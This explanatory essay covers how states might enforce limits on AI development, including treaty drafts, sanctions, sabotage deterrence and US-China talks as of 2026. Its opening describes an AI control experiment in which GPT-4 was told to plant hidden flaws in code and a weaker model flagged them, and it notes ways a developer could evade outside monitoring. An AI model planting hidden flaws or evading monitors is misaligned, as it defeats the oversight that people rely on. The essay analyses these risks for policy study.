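An outside body could use its own AI systems to watch Tarnholm's models, which work too fast and in too many copies for human officers to follow. Greenblatt, Shlegeris and colleagues (2023) tested a small version of this idea. They told GPT-4 to plant hidden flaws in code it wrote, then had GPT-3.5, an older and less capable model, pick out the most suspicious code for closer attention. This worked better than simpler precautions.

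The researchers controlled both models and could see everything GPT-4 wrote. An outside body would have to get that record from Tarnholm continuously. The company could cut the connection, leave out some of its servers or send edited records. Police could go in and reconnect a cable, but they would first have to know that it was disconnected.

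## Could states stop another state's AI project by sanctions or force?

If Tarnholm's second data centre is in a country whose government won't send in the police, other governments can only pressure that government, sabotage the site or attack it. Diplomats first tried to agree on rules for a similar danger, nuclear weapons, in 1946.

### The Baruch Plan and the veto

On 14 June 1946 the financier Bernard Baruch presented the US government's plan to a new UN commission on atomic energy. An international authority would own or manage every dangerous nuclear activity, from uranium mines to the plants that make material for bombs. This would have made breaches easy to recognise. For example, because only the authority could lawfully enrich uranium, inspectors who found a national enrichment plant wouldn't have had to prove what it was for.

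That part of the plan came from a committee under Dean Acheson, then the second most senior official in the State Department. Baruch added a demand that violators be punished swiftly and that no permanent member of the UN Security Council be able to veto its own punishment. Acheson thought this added nothing useful, because punishing a great power would mean war whatever the treaty's terms.

The Soviet Union rejected the plan, which would have made it stop its secret work on a bomb and admit inspectors while the United States kept its own bombs until the new system was running. The Soviet delegate, Andrei Gromyko, proposed that states ban and destroy all atomic bombs first and work out controls later. He also insisted on keeping the veto, since Moscow expected the United States and its allies to outvote it. The commission approved the plan on 30 December by ten votes to none, with the Soviet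 Union and Poland abstaining, but it could not work without Soviet consent. The Soviet Union tested its first bomb in August 1949.

### A draft treaty that allows force

In November 2025, researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American nonprofit, proposed an AI treaty that faces the same two problems: who gives up an advantage first and who can veto enforcement. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) calls for the United States and China to lead a coalition against building *superintelligence*, AI much smarter than people at every mental task. The researchers believe that superintelligence built with present methods could easily wipe out humanity, and that the ban might have to last for decades.

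The draft would limit training by counting FLOP, the arithmetic operations that chips perform. Anyone using more than 10²² FLOP would first need written approval from both an American and a Chinese inspector at the site. Training above 10²⁴ FLOP would be illegal everywhere. That limit is low, since DeepSeek used about three times as much for a model it released in late 2024. People could keep using existing models, but developers could use no more than 10²³ FLOP to train them further.

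Scher and colleagues estimate that 16 H100 chips perform 10²² FLOP in about a week. At that speed, they would need about two years to reach the upper limit. Tarnholm's 100,000 chips would pass it in under three hours, and its 90-day run would use about 800 times the limit. The draft therefore lets people keep up to 16 H100s, worth around $500,000, without monitoring, and gives states 120 days to move all larger groups of chips into declared data centres. According to MIRI's *Summary*, chip factories would also have to accept monitoring or close.

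An Executive Council runs the coalition, and at first its only members are the United States and China. It decides by consensus, so either government can block a decision. A technical body under the council keeps the registers, tests models and proposes changes to the limits. In an emergency its director can change a limit immediately, but the change lapses after 30 days unless both governments approve it.

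### From a tip to an airstrike

Suppose Tarnholm's home state has joined the coalition but has no seat on the council. An engineer tells American officials that the company is training a model on 10,000 undeclared chips in a warehouse, and that the home state's government knows. The table shows how Articles X to XII of the draft would apply.

| Step | Time limit | Who decides |
|---|---|---|
| Ask the home state to explain | Reply within 36 hours, explanation within 5 days | Any member |
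| Inspect the warehouse at short notice | Access within 24 hours of the decision | The US and China together |
| Find that the state has broken the treaty | None | The US and China together |
| Demand the chips, or call for sanctions | None | The US and China together |
| Sabotage, seize or bomb the chips | None, but only as a last resort | Any member with "credible evidence" |
| Judge whether the attack was justified | None | The US and China together |

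Inspectors could reach the warehouse on about the sixth day if the council acted at once. The 10,000 chips would have passed 10²⁴ FLOP on the second day, but by the sixth Tarnholm would have completed less than 1 percent of its planned 900-day run. So the procedure is quick enough to stop a very large project but too slow to stop one that needs to go only slightly over the limit. The home state also has to approve the team, so it could cause delay by objecting to individual inspectors.

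The draft calls the attack in the fifth row a *protective action*. Except in emergencies, members must first try milder measures, such as trade restrictions, asset freezes, visa bans or an appeal to the UN Security Council. The attacking state must announce its purpose, its targets and the conditions under which it will stop. It must limit harm to civilians where practical, and it can't use the attack to seize territory or change a government. The other members promise not to retaliate.

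One government can therefore launch an airstrike if it considers its evidence credible, but an inspection needs the consent of two. This seems backwards, since a mistaken airstrike does far more harm than a mistaken inspection. Scher and colleagues argue that no treaty can stop a state from doing what it thinks its survival requires, so it is better to write down the conditions for an attack. That is true of a superpower, but requiring both governments to agree before an attack might still restrain a government that is unsure of its evidence.

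The United States or China can veto the inspection and the finding when it is the suspect. If either one carries out the attack, it can also veto a later finding that the attack was unjustified. Baruch wanted to abolish the veto on punishment, while MIRI's researchers would keep a veto over everything except the use of force.

*A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, from the website of the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, gives far more states a say than the two-member council does. Its council has 15 members, ten of them elected, and a simple majority can order an inspection. The other members could therefore outvote both superpowers. Moscow feared being outvoted in this way in 1946. Washington and Beijing would probably find the two-member council easier to accept, even though it would restrain them less.

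The legal basis for protective actions is weak. Scher and colleagues rely on the right of self-defence in Article 51 of the UN Charter, but that article concerns an armed attack, and training a model isn't one. In 1981 the Security Council, including the United States, unanimously condemned Israel for bombing an Iraqi reactor. Members of a treaty might consent in advance to such attacks on one another, but the draft treaty also applies to states that never signed it and so haven't consented.

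### Certifying states and banning imports

In *International Governance of Civilian AI*, Trager, Harack and colleagues (2023) propose a much gentler plan that relies on trade. An International AI Organization would certify states whose rules and oversight meet a common standard, without inspecting individual companies. Certified states would ban imports of goods whose supply chains include AI from uncertified states, and could also refuse to sell those states AI chips. If the organization made both restrictions a condition of certification, each newly certified state would add to the pressure on the rest. GovAI's *Proposing an International Governance Regime for Civilian AI* suggests that a few large economies could start without waiting for other states.

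In aviation, similarly, the US Federal Aviation Administration rates other countries' regulators, and airlines from a country with a poor rating can't add new routes to the United States. It downgraded Mexico in May 2021 and restored the rating in September 2023, after Mexico had changed its aviation law. The penalty worked without any threat of force, though it took more than two years.

An import ban on AI would be harder to enforce. Airport officials know which airline a plane belongs to, but a customs officer can't tell whether an engineer designed a car's brakes with an uncertified model. Manufacturers would have to declare which models they and their suppliers used, and many wouldn't know. Trager and colleagues also wrote their plan for civilian AI. Other states would first have to discover a secret military project, and because it may produce nothing for export, they could punish it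 only by banning unrelated goods or withdrawing the certificate for the country's whole AI industry.

### Deterrence by threatened sabotage

In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) assume that states will break AI treaties unless they fear force. They expect that if a state tries to dominate the world through AI, or risks losing control of its AI, rivals will sabotage the project. They call this *Mutual Assured AI Malfunction*, after the nuclear stand-off known as mutual assured destruction. A government that expects sabotage has little reason to start such a project, so in theory nobody has to carry out the threat. They think Mutual Assured AI Malfunction already describes relations between the AI superpowers.

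Hendrycks and colleagues describe an escalation ladder that begins with spying on developers' messages and phones. The next step is covert sabotage, in which an insider corrupts training data or hackers make chips fail more often. Then come open cyberattacks on a data centre's cooling or a nearby power plant, followed by missile strikes. The final step is threatening things unrelated to AI. They think missiles would probably be unnecessary. They also doubt that a state could protect itself by building its data centre underground, which would take three to five times as long as building an ordinary one and could raise the project's cost to several hundred billion dollars.

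Covert sabotage delays a project, but it is a poor deterrent. Training runs often go wrong for ordinary reasons, so engineers may blame a software fault and start again, and their government may never learn that a rival was prepared to act. A state that wants to deter has to reveal some of what it can do, and the other side then learns what to repair. Hendrycks and colleagues want each side's readiness to sabotage to be common knowledge, but they also value attacks that leave few signs of intrusion, and no single attack can serve both purposes.

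*AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) describes a similar regime and concludes that it is stable only if each side can see what the other is doing and can sabotage it. Better computer security would weaken both conditions. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) warns that if projects became very hard to hack or otherwise sabotage, only the threat of missile attack would remain, and the situation would be dangerously unstable. Hendrycks and colleagues propose that rivals agree not to fortify their data centres, much as the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to limit missile defences in 1972. They also want developers to keep out terrorists but not superpowers. This would be hard for any developer, because a flaw that lets in a foreign intelligence service may also let in a criminal gang.

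The threat of sabotage could also support inspections, because a state that fears it can invite its rivals to check that a data centre is used only to answer customers' questions. In that case the absence of a treaty would be temporary, and Hendrycks and colleagues expect states to adopt verification during the stand-off.

### A small state, a nuclear power and a cheating partner

All three plans work best against a small state without nuclear weapons, because it can't make advanced chips, needs foreign customers, and can't defend a data centre against the United States or China. A powerful ally could still shield it from sanctions. With sabotage, a small state could be punished for its own project but could hardly threaten an American one, so unlike a superpower, it would get no protection in return for its restraint.

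Against a nuclear-armed state, trade and chip bans carry much less risk of war than an attack, but they work slowly. North Korea has also shown that a government can accept severe isolation to keep a weapon. The credibility of a threat of force depends mostly on how dangerous the threatening government thinks AI is. Suppose it believes that a rival's project has a 10 percent chance of killing everyone, that bombing the site would halve that chance by buying time, and that there is a 2 percent chance the rival would respond with nuclear war. Bombing would then remove 5 percentage points of catastrophic risk and add about 2. For a government that puts the danger from AI at 0.1 percent, bombing would remove only 0.05 points and add the same 2. If the rival thinks it faces the second kind of government, it will ignore the threat.

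Scher and colleagues accept that neither the US nor the Chinese government was worried enough in 2025 to halt AI development. Hendrycks and colleagues partly solve this problem, because a government that doesn't fear losing control of AI may still fear a rival's new weapons. But that fear would also give it a reason to build such weapons first.

MIRI's draft treaty probably works about as well as any treaty could when an ordinary coalition member cheats, because the United States and China can act together. If one of those two cheats, its veto blocks the council from acting, and the other has to decide alone whether to attack a nuclear power. Under the certification plan, an international body could withdraw a superpower's certificate, but members would then have to refuse a large share of American or Chinese goods, and would try hard to find a reason not to. Without a treaty, enforcement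 depends entirely on the other superpower's spies and hackers. So in all three plans, the main restraint on a cheating superpower is the other superpower.

### False alarms and the temptation to strike early

Governments could easily attack an innocent project. Suppose intelligence agencies examine 100 suspicious data centres, one of which hosts a forbidden training run. They identify a real violation 90 percent of the time and wrongly accuse an innocent site 5 percent of the time. On average they accuse about six sites, and each accusation has only about a 15 percent chance of being correct. If an independent inspection of an accused site, with the same error rates, also finds a violation, the chance rises to about 77 percent.

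This is a strong argument for inspecting before attacking, which the MIRI draft normally encourages. But in "emergencies and time-sensitive situations" the draft drops the requirement to try other measures first, and a government that fears superintelligence may think every case qualifies. Inspection is also a much weaker second check if the inspectors rely on the same informant as the analysts.

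A strike on a data centre achieves little once the finished weights have been copied elsewhere, so a government that intends to attack will want to do so before training ends, when the evidence is weakest. The draft permits action against a state that "imminently intends" to break the rules, so an attacker could act on a guess about intentions. A suspected state that expects this has reason to hide the project or finish it sooner.

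Hendrycks and colleagues recall that American officials seriously considered crippling China's nuclear programme in the early 1960s. The officials held back, China tested a bomb in 1964, and the two countries have avoided nuclear war since. This counts against the idea that a state must always strike while it can. Someone who expects superintelligence to escape everyone's control would reply that China's leaders could at least be deterred from using their bomb.

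With more warning time, states would be less tempted to strike early. Scher and colleagues at MIRI admit that leaving chips in place allows a state that abandons the treaty to resume quickly. Destroying the chips and the factories that make them might extend the warning to a decade or more, but the world would lose the medical research, translation and everything else people now do with those chips. The researchers preferred to keep the chips and monitor them.

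### Can an attack stay limited?

The promise not to retaliate in MIRI's draft treaty would be hardest to keep just after an attack. If one member bombed another's data centre, perhaps killing engineers, the attacked state would face strong pressure at home to hit back. A state outside the treaty would never have made the promise. The obvious target for either would be the attacker's own data centres, which also run software for hospitals and banks, so the damage could spread well beyond the two AI projects.

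Hendrycks and colleagues recommend building large data centres far from cities and agreeing in advance what each kind of attack means, so that neither side mistakes a cyberattack for the start of a war. Remote sites would save lives in an attack. Such an agreement is less reliable, because hackers who cut a data centre's power may also black out a nearby air-defence radar, and the defender would have to guess within minutes whether the radar blackout was deliberate.

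MIRI's draft cites the 2025 strikes on Iran as a precedent for protective actions, but those strikes ended inspections there. The 1981 attack on Iraq's reactor is not an encouraging precedent either, since the historian Målfrid Braut-Hegghammer has argued that it pushed Iraq into a larger and more secret weapons programme. An AI operator whose first data centre was bombed would presumably spread its next project over many small sites.

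### Limits that move

Scher and colleagues would prefer to limit what a model can do, but nobody can reliably predict that before training, so they limit the number of operations (FLOP) instead, which is at least clear. They cite an estimate that each year developers need only about a third as many operations as the year before to reach the same capability. If that continued for five years, the limit would have to fall from 10²⁴ to about 4 × 10²¹ FLOP to keep models at the same capability. 16 H100s could do that much in three days, so inspectors would be looking for a few machines in an office instead of a data centre.

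The draft therefore also bans research that makes general-purpose AI more capable or much cheaper to train. To check compliance, American and Chinese officials would interview researchers, track where they work and place auditors in high-risk organisations. That may be feasible for the roughly 5,000 technical staff whom Scher and colleagues count at the leading companies, but they concede that a few people working on a completely different kind of AI might need only ordinary computers. The draft's offer of asylum to people who report violations would help less against such a small team.

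States have not agreed on the point at which an AI project would trigger threatened sabotage. Hendrycks and colleagues want states to target "destabilizing" projects and spare ordinary services. Their clearest example is a project in which AI systems do all the research on the next generation of AI. But companies will hand over that research gradually, and rivals may disagree by years about when a company has gone too far. Governments would need to agree on a measurable sign that it has, which would be a good part of the work of negotiating a treaty.

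### Who gives up what?

MIRI's draft treaty would burden its members very unequally. The United States would give up its lead, as Scher and colleagues acknowledge. American and Chinese companies could keep using the powerful models they already have, while India or Brazil could never train one as large. The two council members could also amend the treaty by themselves, and every other member would be bound by the change. A member that objected could leave only after a year's notice, and would have to hand over or disable all its large groups of chips. It could still be attacked if it later tried to build superintelligence.

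Scher and colleagues expect other countries to join once they understand the danger, and suggest offering them security and access to AI for permitted uses. They also leave room for more council members. Almost every state has joined the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, even though it lets only five countries keep nuclear weapons. But many of the other members never wanted nuclear weapons, whereas nearly all of them want AI. A country that gave up its own models would need firm guarantees of access to another country's, especially after the US government cut off foreign users of two Anthropic models overnight.

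The two enforcers, the United States and China, might also agree to exempt themselves. The technical body can allow training above the limit for activities its director considers safe, and the director depends on both governments for the job. If both wanted an exception for military AI, no other member could stop them. An elected council would make this harder if the two governments agreed to join it.

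MIRI's researchers mention a way for the two superpowers to restrain each other without bombing. Each could install a switch in the other's data centres that permanently disables the chips. If one cheated, the other could disable its chips within minutes, without casualties. But a hacker who took over the switch, or an official who believed a false alarm, could disable much of a country's computing, and it is hard to imagine either military accepting that risk.

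### What governments had accepted by December 2026

In late September 2026, Donald Trump and Xi Jinping agreed in Washington to hold regular talks on AI and to create a channel for communicating about AI incidents. According to ChinaTechNews' *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026), both governments say the talks are for exchanging views on risks and benefits. The White House calls them the Super Intelligence Dialogue and China's State Council calls them the AI Dialogue, although Beijing has said it respects the American wording, as Mint's *US-China AI hotline?* reports.

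The Greek outlet InfoCom points out that the White House announced the channel without giving a date for opening it, defining an incident or specifying what the two sides would tell each other. The governments planned the next round of talks for November, but it is unclear whether those talks produced anything.

Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, said in VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel* that both countries would first need to make their own companies report serious incidents, then agree on which ones to pass on. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution expects them to focus on serious harm, such as an accidental AI cyberattack that shuts down a hospital. Chris McGuire, the former White House official who criticised the Megaspeed listing, thinks the September results may be close to the most that US-China relations currently allow.

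The channel would still be useful. If an American company's agent accidentally broke into a Chinese power company's systems, a quick and honest message could stop Beijing from treating it as an attack. That would reduce the risk of escalation, which is a problem in every plan that involves sabotage or force. The channel wouldn't help stop a deliberate project.

MIRI's researchers sketch six stages towards their treaty. The second includes secure channels between American and Chinese officials and advance notice of large training runs, but the September agreement doesn't include advance notice. Negotiations on binding limits come in the third stage and enforcement in the fourth. The United States and China have agreed to talk, but neither has promised to limit its own training, admit the other's inspectors or act against a third country.

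The UN Security Council can already order sanctions or authorise force against any state whose AI project it considers a threat to peace. But the United States and China can each veto such measures, so for now the Council could act only against a project that both governments wanted to stop.
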